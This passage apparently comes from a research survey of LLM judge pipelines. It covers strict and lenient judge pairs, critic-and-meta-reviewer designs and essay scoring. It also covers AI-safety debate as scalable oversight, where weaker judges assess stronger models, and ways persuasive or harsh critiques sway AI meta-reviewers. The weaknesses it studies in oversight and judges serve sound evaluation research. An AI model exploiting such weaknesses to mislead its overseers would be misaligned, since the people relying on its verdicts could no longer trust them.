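The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below shows the single judge's result first, then the result from the strict and lenient pair.

| Model | Essays: RMSE | Essays: correlation | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 / 1.207 | 0.516 / 0.315 | 1.093 / 1.664 | 0.481 / 0.296 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 / 0.600 | 0.409 / 0.295 | 0.460 / 0.469 | 0.273 / 0.266 |
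| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 / 0.922 | 0.554 / 0.444 | 0.575 / 0.490 | 0.415 / 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 / 0.526 | 0.532 / 0.492 | 0.414 / 0.457 | 0.540 / 0.529 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.640 / 1.077 | 0.477 / 0.473 | 0.750 / 0.831 | 0.449 / 0.460 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.938 / 1.281 | 0.534 / 0.527 | 0.799 / 0.969 | 0.590 / 0.612 |

With the two Qwen3.5 models, the newest in the test, the pair ranked texts about as well as the single judge did. Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from the overall level of the scores. On essays, the joint mean for Qwen3.5 27B fell from 2.76 in the first round to 2.32 in the last, which is 1.17 below the human mean. Mean squared error equals the squared offset plus the variance of the errors, so adding 1.17 to every score would reduce the RMSE from 1.28 to about √(1.28² − 1.17²) = 0.52. GPT-4o-mini had a similar offset but also lost much of its ability to rank the essays,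 and adding a constant to its scores would not change their ranking.

Two models largely avoided the downward drift. Gemma 3 27B's joint essay scores stayed near the human mean while its two judges moved from 0.47 points apart to 0.08. Gemma 3 4B's judges hardly converged, and their average also stayed near the human mean. Agreement between the judges is a poor sign that they are right, since Qwen3.5 9B's judges moved from a full point apart to less than a tenth after one exchange, but agreed on scores that were much too low.

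Song and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times and found p < 0.0001 for the single judge's advantage over the pair on both tasks. They kept the six models fixed, so the tests show that the average result for these models would probably hold on similar texts, but not that it would hold for other models. The pair had the larger error with five of the six models on each task, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. For the strict judge alone, the change in level was significant on both tasks, but the change in ranking was not (p = 0.54 on essays and 0.21 on summaries).

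Using different models for the two judges didn't remove the problem. With Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5 9B as the lenient one, the error was 0.746 on essays and 0.587 on summaries. Swapping their roles raised the errors to 1.143 and 0.877. These large differences fit the finding that the strict role dominates. The best of the four mixed pairings had errors of 0.639 on essays and 0.505 on summaries, compared with 0.528 and 0.414 for a single call to Gemma 3 27B.

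All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Song and colleagues suppressed the reasoning that some of them can do before answering. Stance prompts may affect better judges less. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on deciding whether answers were correct. A lenient prompt made Llama 3.1 8B 10.2% worse because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict prompt made Phi-4-mini 11.9% worse when it was allowed a long answer. The best judges' results barely changed, and those for Qwen3 14B varied by only 0.08% across six personas.

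That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to essays. Qwen3.5 27B is newer and larger than Qwen3 14B, and the strict prompt still raised its essay error from 0.938 to 1.472. A judge can ignore its stance when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but there is no such clear answer to whether an essay's organisation deserves a 3 or a 4.

### Why CourtEval gained on the same benchmark

On SummEval, CourtEval with GPT-4o raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.517 to 0.621, while Song and colleagues' pair lowered it from 0.458 to 0.409. Both systems use opposed roles and several rounds, but they differ in at least six ways.

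| | CourtEval | Strict and lenient pair |
|---|---|---|
| What the roles oppose | the critic attacks the current score, the defender answers | one judge is always strict, the other always lenient |
| Who decides | one grader, after reading both | nobody; the two scores are averaged |
| Baseline | G-Eval, a separate system with a different prompt | a single judge with the same criteria and output format |
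| Summaries | 1,600 from 16 systems | 700 from seven systems |
| Correlation | within each article, then averaged | no grouping by article described |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 |

The most likely cause is that the strict judge pushes scores down whatever the text is like, while the critics in CourtEval and DEBATE can push them up or down.

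The grader probably matters too. Kumar and colleagues let the grader reject either side's case, whereas the strict judge's score makes up half of the average and the strict judge can also persuade the lenient one. Other ways of combining the scores, which Song and colleagues list as untested, could hardly have helped if applied after the last round. On summaries, the two judges ended only 0.076 points apart. Giving all the weight to the lenient judge would have raised the mean score by at most 0.04, and the mean was 0.45 too low. To help, a meta-reviewer would have to read the original reviews, written before the judges persuaded each other.

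CourtEval also had an advantage over its baseline because it reasoned step by step, while the baseline returned only a score. In Song and colleagues' experiment, every judge gives its scores before its reasons, so the explanations can't improve the single judge's scores or the pair's first-round scores. This order makes the experiment a fairer test of using opposing judges, though it may also have produced weak reviews for the other judge to read.

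Weak models are a less convincing explanation, because CourtEval reported gains even with GPT-3.5, which is older than every model Song and colleagues used. Differences in which summaries were chosen and how the correlation was calculated could easily explain the gap between the baselines (0.517 and 0.458). They are less likely to explain why one system gained and the other lost, because each study compared its own conditions on the same texts.

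Running both designs with the same model, baseline prompt and summaries would distinguish between these explanations. The most useful addition would be a neutral meta-reviewer that reads the strict and lenient judges' first reviews and gives its own score.

### Opposed stances on a yes-or-no question

Opposed stances can help when they are only a starting point and the question has a definite answer. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) examined whether summaries contain only information their sources support. They had noticed that a model told that a summary is unfaithful can often find sound reasons why, which it would otherwise miss.

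The MADISSE system initially assigns two evaluators the stance that the summary is faithful and two the stance that it is not. They argue for up to three rounds and may change their stance, since the later prompts leave out the assigned one. If all four agree, the debate stops. Otherwise, several adjudicators read the final arguments, each in a different random order, and decide by majority vote.

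Koupaee and colleagues also ran the debate without assigned beliefs. These are the balanced accuracies with Llama 3 70B on four sets of summaries:

| Judge | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Majority vote of repeated calls | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Debate without assigned beliefs | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
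| Debate with opposed beliefs | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Averaged over the four sets, assigning evaluators opposed beliefs added 5.3 points to a debate that was otherwise no better than a vote. This is some of the best evidence that opposition itself can improve a verdict. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators without opposed beliefs probably agree sooner and so use fewer calls. On CNN, the gain over the vote also disappears under Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0.34 for both methods.

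The assigned beliefs made the system miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. This greater strictness resembles the shift toward lower scores in Song and colleagues' experiment, but the single calls here had been missing many errors. Song and colleagues' single judges for essays and summaries already scored below the human mean, so extra strictness moved their scores further from the human raters' scores.

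A pipeline designer should therefore check whether the single judge is too lenient or too harsh before adding a critic. A critic can help if the judge approves too much, but one with a fixed negative stance will probably make an already harsh judge worse, and adding a lenient critic may not be enough to offset that.

### An advocate and a critic for English essays

Essay scoring also has a pipeline closer to the standard design, with separate arguments and a meta-reviewer. *Application of Multi-Agent Systems for Essay Scoring* (Keramati and Warschauer, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, describes a debate system in which an advocate presents an essay's strengths on one trait, such as organisation, and a critic, called the skeptic, replies with its weaknesses. Neither gives a score. A scorer acts as the meta-reviewer after reading the exchange.

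*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a single call. It added a search step that gives the meta-reviewer similar essays with known human scores, one for each possible score. The paper tested the system on two sets of American school essays, one of grade 7 stories about patience and one of grade 10 stories about laughter.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

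κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that get score i from the judge and j from the human raters, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The penalty for being off by two points on an essay is four times the penalty for being off by one.

The table gives kappa averaged over the traits in each set. The full system's results match those reported for GPT-4o-mini, so the whole comparison seems to use that model.

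| Judge | Grade 7 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all traits | 0.238 | 0.210 |
| Separate judging of each trait | 0.288 | 0.450 |
| Advocate, critic and meta-reviewer for each trait | 0.288 | 0.507 |
| Separate judging, with scored examples | 0.445 | 0.498 |
| Full system, with debate and examples | 0.450 | 0.573 |

On the grade 10 essays, kappa is 0.297 higher with the debate than with the single call. Judging each trait separately, with no advocate or critic, accounts for 0.240 of that gain, and the debate adds the remaining 0.057. On the grade 7 essays, the debate adds nothing. With scored examples, it adds 0.005 and 0.075 on the two sets of essays. The examples help much more than the debate on the grade 7 essays and about as much on the grade 10 essays.

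Keramati and colleagues describe the separate judging as using one judge per trait in their main text, but several independent judges per trait, with averaged scores, in an appendix. If the main text is right, the debate used three calls for each baseline call. If the appendix is right, the two methods used close to the same number of calls, which makes the debate's small lead on the grade 10 essays more impressive.

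They ran each configuration once, and the results for single traits don't suggest a stable effect. With examples available, adding the debate lowered kappa for the ideas trait from 0.56 to 0.43 on the grade 7 essays and raised it from 0.45 to 0.59 on the grade 10 essays. They conclude that debate helps with higher-level traits, but for this trait it helped on only one of these two essay sets.

The debate may still help a judge give scores near the ends of the scale. Among grade 7 scores where at least one rater had given the lowest or highest mark, separate judging came within a point of that mark 42% of the time, and adding the debate raised this to 58%. With examples, it rose from 75% to 80%. But on the grade 10 essays, the debate without examples lowered the figure from 76% to 64%, though there were only 67 such scores.

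The negative side's arguments could also distort this meta-reviewer's scores. When it received only those arguments, in what Keramati and colleagues call a skeptic-only transcript, average kappa fell to about 0.03 on the grade 7 essays and 0.11 on the grade 10 essays. Both are worse than a single call with no debate, even though the meta-reviewer still had its scored examples. With both sides' arguments in the transcript, a second round of debate reduced average kappa from 0.235 to 0.05 on the grade 7 essays and from 0.54 to 0.23 on the grade 10 essays.

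Even the full system made most of its large errors by scoring too low. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 scores that were more than a point from the human average although the human raters were within a point of each other. The system had scored too low in 146 of them. In 46 of those, the main cause was that the system treated placeholders replacing names and dates in the published essays as the student's mistakes. Of the remaining 127 errors, 100 were still too low. The system therefore tended to score too low, as Song and colleagues' pair did, even though here a meta-reviewer made the decision and the advocate had its own turn.

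The meta-reviewer also receives a confidence value for each argument, based on the probability the model gave to the argument's first token. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, found that such confidence signals, including those from the first few tokens, track the quality of the critic's arguments less well than the advocate's. A meta-reviewer that gives more weight to confident arguments would therefore rely on a weaker signal for the critic, whose mistakes seem to do more harm.

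## Debate before a judge who has not read the source

In most of the pipelines so far, the meta-reviewer could read the item being judged. D3's judge, for instance, sees both answers as well as the advocates' arguments. AI safety researchers have also studied debates in which the advocates have read a source that the judge hasn't. Some of debate's largest gains occur in this setting, but mostly because the judge can't read the source, so they are weak evidence of how debate would perform in a pipeline whose calls all read the same text.

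### Debate as oversight

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how people could supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. They proposed training two systems to compete. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question to test by experiment. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't assess the moves but can count the score at the end.

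When a question involves more material than the judge can take in, the debaters may reveal parts of it. Irving and colleagues say this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. Debating whether a coin landed heads, for example, is not useful if the coin stays covered. In their small test, two agents argued over a picture of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier, which received only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

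### A story the judge could not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and paired the correct answer to each question with the most tempting wrong one. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens.

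1. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story, and each defends one of the answers.
2. They argue for three rounds, writing at the same time and using at most 150 words per turn. Each debater drafts 16 versions of every argument, and another model call picks the most persuasive.
3. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified.
4. The judge, who hasn't seen the story, reads the debate and chooses an answer. Its instructions are to trust only verified quotations.

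For comparison, a single adviser read the story and argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The adviser could also use verified quotations. It had 300 words per turn, so the judge read about as much text as in a debate.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
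| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

Without debate, the LLM judge had only the question and was guessing, so a better prompt or extra votes could not have produced this gain. A single call given the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed (76 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap between guessing and having the story.

Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the quotations. The LLM judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations. With only the quotations, it was more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, because the arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

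Quotations were not enough by themselves, though, since the single adviser could quote too. An adviser with the wrong answer can choose passages that fit it and leave out the rest. In 74% of the mistakes human judges made after hearing an adviser, they had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Opposition helped here because the opponent in a debate has read the same story and gains by quoting the missing passage, which makes evidence harder to hide. The most common problem in the debates that misled people, present in 67% of them, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

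The single adviser is a weak baseline for the LLM judge. It defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would have scored 50%. The LLM judge scored 54%, which is hardly better.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden source

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the result held more widely, using nine tasks with 128 two-answer questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the single adviser. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

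In three tasks, only the debaters and the adviser could read an article relevant to the question. In the other six, the judge had the same material as they did.

| Tasks | Hidden source? | Debate compared with the judge answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Three reading tasks | yes | better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Five text tasks, including logic, arithmetic and science | no | better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
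| One task with images | no | no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.5 (p = 0.11) |

On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it read the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, only one of the five comparisons favoured debate, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it is the lowest of five. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

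Khan and colleagues found similar results in earlier trials. When GPT-4 played every role and no information was hidden from the judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2.

Debate beat the single adviser on the text tasks, including those with no hidden source. But as in the earlier study, the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In a second comparison, Kenton and colleagues looked only at the runs in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would have done well. Judges believed the adviser as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching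 debates, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

Debate may have helped so little when nothing was hidden from the judge because the judge reasoned poorly. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from the logic task in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use it.

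### New evidence and redirected attention

In an invented story, a spaceship loses air, and a judge who hasn't read the story has to decide whether the cause was sabotage or a careless repair. The advocate for sabotage quotes "The hose had been cut clean through." The other advocate quotes a later line, "It was the length he had trimmed himself, in dock, and never clamped." A program confirms that both quotes are in the text. The judge now has two facts about the story that it couldn't have learned otherwise, and the second explains how the hose came to be cut.

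Suppose the judge initially considers careless repair and sabotage equally likely, and an advocate for the repair could find a passage this explicit in 30% of stories where the repair was the cause but only 3% of those where it was sabotage. By Bayes' rule, the quotation multiplies the odds of careless repair by ten, raising its probability from 50% to 91%. If no program checked the quotations, an advocate could invent the passage in either case, so the quotation would leave the judge near 50%.

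In other cases, the judge has read everything the critic has. For example, a user asks for the average speed of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The chatbot answers 45 km/h, and a single-call judge accepts that. In a pipeline, the critic objects that the trip out takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours and averages 40 km/h. The critic used only numbers from the question, so all it did was direct the judge's attention to the step that needs checking. A judge that does the division will reject the chatbot's answer, but one that doesn't will have only two conflicting answers to choose between.

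For an ideal judge, critiques of the second kind would be worthless. If the same model writes them from the item x alone, then

P(answer is correct | x, critiques) = P(answer is correct | x),

because an ideal judge would already have drawn every conclusion that the critiques contain. Real judges overlook things, so redirecting their attention can still help, but the most it can do is bring a judge up to what it could have worked out from x. A verified quotation from a hidden source would help even the ideal judge.

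Some pipelines fall between these two cases. For example, the critic may read the same item as the judge but be a stronger model, so its critique can contain knowledge or reasoning the judge could not have produced.

### Tests with newer models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested that intermediate case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution, either alone or with a critique from a second copy of the strong model. The critic was not assigned a stance and could agree with the solution.

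The metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows the share of a sample of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from one critique | Judge checked: alone / with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +0.185 | 94% / 97% |
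| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +0.177 | 78% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +0.140 | 98% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | −0.016 | 67% / 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | +0.023 | 61% / 25% |

Only the first three changes, all gains, are statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critique to summarise. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

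In the first pair, the judge with a critique accepted wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often and right ones about 2 points more often, so the gain did not come just from the judge being stricter.

Much of that gain, however, was available without a critic. The lone judge's macro-F1 was 0.661, and adding one critique raised it to 0.846. Simplifying the judge's prompt, mainly by removing instructions to be sceptical and to trace an example by hand, raised the lone judge's score to 0.746. Using the critic's stronger model as the lone judge, with the original prompt, gave 0.801, about three quarters of the gain.

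The stronger judge still improved from 0.801 to 0.847 when it read a critique by another copy of itself. The critic knew nothing that the judge didn't, so the critique seems to have helped by redirecting the judge's attention, although a second attempt by the judge alone might have helped as much. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare the critique with a vote of several judgements made without one. On two of the pairs, they replaced the critic with a second advocate that had its own solution, but this still did worse than debate.

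The final judge may also have added little. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with the critique was within 0.03 of the critic's own, if we count the critic's agreement or disagreement as a verdict. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares the same judge's verdicts before and after a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They argued from what they knew, with no hidden text to draw on.

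| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and the human judges were statistically significant. Gemma ended up at about chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits the human judges, who were not experts, better than the models, which probably already knew most of the facts.

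The 16-point gain for people is less impressive than it looks. They started below 50%, so a debate that only led them to guess at random would have raised their score by almost 9 points. With roughly 100 people in each condition, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. They also had no way to verify what the debaters told them, unlike the human judges in the QuALITY experiment, who had checked quotations and reached 88%.

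Fixed sides may be part of the problem when the judge can't check the arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave judges expert-level questions on which two stronger models had disagreed. When each model had to defend its first answer to the end, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. One of the two answers was correct, so guessing would have done as well. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models instead looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could adopt each other's answer. The models often settle the question this way before the judge has to, which helps only if they are honest and tend to change their minds in the right direction.

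## What a meta-reviewer takes over from the reviews it reads

A meta-reviewer can improve on the reviews it reads only if it can tell a good criticism from a bad one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the May 2026 study of papers from Nature-family journals, tested whether AI meta-reviewers can do this. Its 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Two scientists independently rated every criticism for 27 of those papers, which gave the researchers 908 criticisms to use in the test.

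### Rating one criticism at a time

Each rater first judged whether a criticism's main point was correct. If it was, they rated the criticism as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. The AI meta-reviewers made the same judgments. They could open the manuscript, figures and submitted code and search the web, whereas the AI Scientist's area chair saw only the reviews.

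This table shows how often each rater agreed with the first expert.

| Rater | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models matched the first expert about as closely as the second expert did. The correctness figures are less impressive than they look, though, because most of the criticisms were right. Both experts accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms and both rejected only 36, so a rater that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the first expert at least 82% of the time.

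The 36 bad criticisms are a harder test. By the researchers' count, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of them and rejected 41 of the 743 good ones. (The published agreement rates imply about 97 such errors instead of 54, so the count may come from a different run.)

In the 41 wrong rejections, GPT-5.4 typically found something in the paper that answered part of a criticism and treated the whole criticism as answered. For example, one reviewer asked a paper to report its sample sizes in a consistent place, and GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually did report them. The 13 wrong acceptances mostly involved confident technical language. In one, an AI reviewer claimed that a paper's estimates were "mathematically impossible" with its kind of data, and GPT-5.4 agreed, although the paper's method corrected for that problem. AI reviewers wrote ten of these 13 criticisms but only 37% of all criticisms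 in the test. This is a concern for critique pipelines, because their critic is also a model and writes in the same style.

It is unclear whether a meta-reviewer is less reliable when it judges criticisms by its own model family. GPT-5.4 agreed with the first expert about correctness on 90.0% of the criticisms written by GPT-5.2, compared with 85.3% of all AI-written criticisms. The corresponding figures were 52.5% and 59.4% for significance, and 93.1% and 91.8% for evidence. The Claude and Gemini meta-reviewers each showed a different pattern. The researchers call this an uneven self-enhancement bias, but agreement rates can't show favouritism, since a rater can also disagree with an expert by being too harsh. The differences could also easily be noise, because each family wrote only about 113 of these criticisms, giving a margin of error of roughly ±6 points for correctness and ±9 for significance.

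### Flaws that both models miss

The AI meta-reviewers agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the experts. Any two models gave the same significance rating to 85–89% of the criticisms, while a model and an expert agreed on 54–65%, and the two experts agreed on 60%. The models seem to judge what matters in a paper by a shared standard that the experts don't hold.

They also seem to share mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, the share of items on which two raters both differ from the expert is

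(a + b − d)/2,

where a and b are the rates at which each rater differs from the expert and d is the rate at which they differ from each other. For correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 differed from the first expert on 12.1% of criticisms, GPT-5.4 on 18.0%, and the two models from each other on 9.0%. Both therefore differed from the expert on about 10.6%. In other words, when Claude disagreed with the expert, GPT-5.4 did so too 87% of the time. Some overlap is natural because the first expert must sometimes be wrong, but the second expert sided with Claude in only about 48% of those cases. These two models come from different companies, so mixing models would not have made their errors independent.

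This matters because a second reader is only useful for flaws that the first one misses. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a critic and a meta-reviewer would each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, such as a false belief that both hold, both miss it 30% of the time and the second reader adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses,

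P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, which is already about halfway back to the single reader's 30%.

Even with independent misses, 9% is optimistic because it assumes that the meta-reviewer accepts every valid objection it had not thought of itself. In 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, only the critic would notice the flaw. If the meta-reviewer wrongly dismissed a third of those objections, another 7% of flaws would get through, for a total of 16%. If it stopped looking for flaws and trusted the critic, it would miss the same 30% as the critic. Some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested behaved similarly, and mostly stopped checking solutions once they had a critique to read.

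Adding more AI critics may not help much either. When the researchers compared criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, two criticisms from AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

### How much the critique changes the verdict

A meta-reviewer can also inherit a critic's harshness. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) studied this with submissions to ICLR 2027 that were still under review, so the models could not have memorised the decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of a sample of papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, from September, did so for 12%. Of the human reviews of these papers, 31% were on the accept side.

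To find out whether the newer model wrote harsher critiques or just scored more harshly, Guo removed every score and every sentence about acceptance from the reviews. Each version then rated both versions' critiques in a fresh session, without seeing the papers. Replacing the older Opus critiques with the newer ones lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points on 79 papers, and the same swap between two Gemini versions lowered it by 51 points on 24 papers. The drop for the Opus critiques was also 35 points when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the judge, so the drop does not depend on a model rating its own writing.

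Showing the judge the paper as well as the critiques helped only modestly. On the 22 papers where Guo tried this with Opus, swapping the critiques lowered acceptances by 36 points, compared with 47 points when the judge saw only the critiques. For a pair of GPT versions, the swap lowered acceptances by 21 points with the paper and 4 points without it, but without the paper both versions rejected nearly everything, so there was little room for a drop. The swap affected the newer Opus judge less than the older one (23 points against 50), perhaps partly because the newer judge accepted fewer papers before the swap.

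A lower rating is not necessarily a mistake, because a judge should think less of a paper when a critic finds more wrong with it. Most of the effect (24 points) remained after Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language that kept each technical point. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. The newer critic was therefore about as accurate but far more thorough, or more pedantic. The longer list probably explains some of the drop, and its length depends on the critic as well as the paper. Upgrading the critic in a pipeline could lead to many more rejections even if the submissions haven't changed.

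*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested whether a meta-reviewer can discount bad reviews. As the meta-reviewer, GPT-4o read each of 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, its reviews and the authors' reply, and gave a score from 1 to 10. The researchers then altered the reviews by making their tone hostile, adding false criticisms, or changing a favourable recommendation to "strong reject" with a score of 1. The table shows the average change in the meta-reviewer's score under three prompts.

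| Change to the reviews | Overall score only | ICLR template with brief reasons | Separate score for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| False criticisms | +0.27 | +0.42 | +0.06 |
| "Strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.58 | −0.01 |

Changing the recommendation had by far the largest effect, but that effect almost disappeared when the meta-reviewer had to score qualities such as soundness and presentation separately. Separate scoring would be easy to try in other pipelines.

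The rises are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that the meta-reviewer mistook hostile or false criticism for thoroughness. But its scores also rose when they damaged the paper itself, for example by cutting details of the method, and when they made the authors' reply worse. GPT-4o wrote all these alterations, and Li and colleagues suspect that it prefers its own text. They had no control in which GPT-4o reworded the reviews without adding faults, so we can't tell whether the false criticisms raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

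Hiding the critics' recommendations from the meta-reviewer would prevent the largest effect in the table, but the verdicts still moved a great deal in the Opus and Gemini experiments, where the critiques contained no recommendations. Song and colleagues' strict and lenient judges also made larger errors when they couldn't see each other's scores.

### Reading order, pressure and conformity

A meta-reviewer that tends to agree with the first critique it receives may be responding to that critique's position in the prompt, yielding to an argument against a score it has already given, or following the majority of the other reviewers. These causes need different remedies, but studies often fail to distinguish them.

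There is little good evidence on whether the order in which a meta-reviewer reads the reviews affects its decision. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, used regression to estimate how much weight each review had in the final decisions on 50 papers. The first review had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o decided and 0.193 when the human committee did. They call this anchoring, but they report no margins of error and never changed the order of the reviews.

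*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) varied the order of the evidence for 100 papers. Its system writes a meta-review from pieces of evidence with numerical weights. Sorting the evidence by weight instead of shuffling it raised the meta-review's quality score only from 28.94 to 29.15. Removing the weights lowered it to 27.82. Order mattered little here, but the score measures the quality of the text, not of the decision.

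Nobody seems to have tested how often a meta-reviewer changes its verdict when the same two opposed critiques are swapped. Such a test would need to control for random variation, as Lukassen and colleagues did when they swapped pairs of answers. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the two images were swapped, but also 10.5% when it received the same question again. For critiques, the test would take three meta-reviewer calls per item: two with the critiques in the original order and one with them swapped.

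Pressure has clearer effects. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented models with two conflicting arguments, either side by side or in a conversation where the model had already given the first as its own answer and a user replied with the second. Models accepted the same argument more often when it came as a rebuttal. A meta-reviewer that gives a score and then faces a critic, as in DEBATE and CourtEval, may therefore yield more easily than one that reads both critiques before scoring. However, the challenger in this experiment was a user, and a model may defer less to another reviewer. Kumar and colleagues also thought ChatEval's agents yielded too quickly.

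A meta-reviewer's earlier judgements can also affect its later ones. In the Nature-family study, GPT-5.4 rated all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. For one paper, it read some misplaced comments and decided that a human reviewer had assessed the wrong manuscript. It then dismissed that reviewer's later points, including several about the right paper, with nearly the same sentence each time. A separate call for each criticism would have avoided this.

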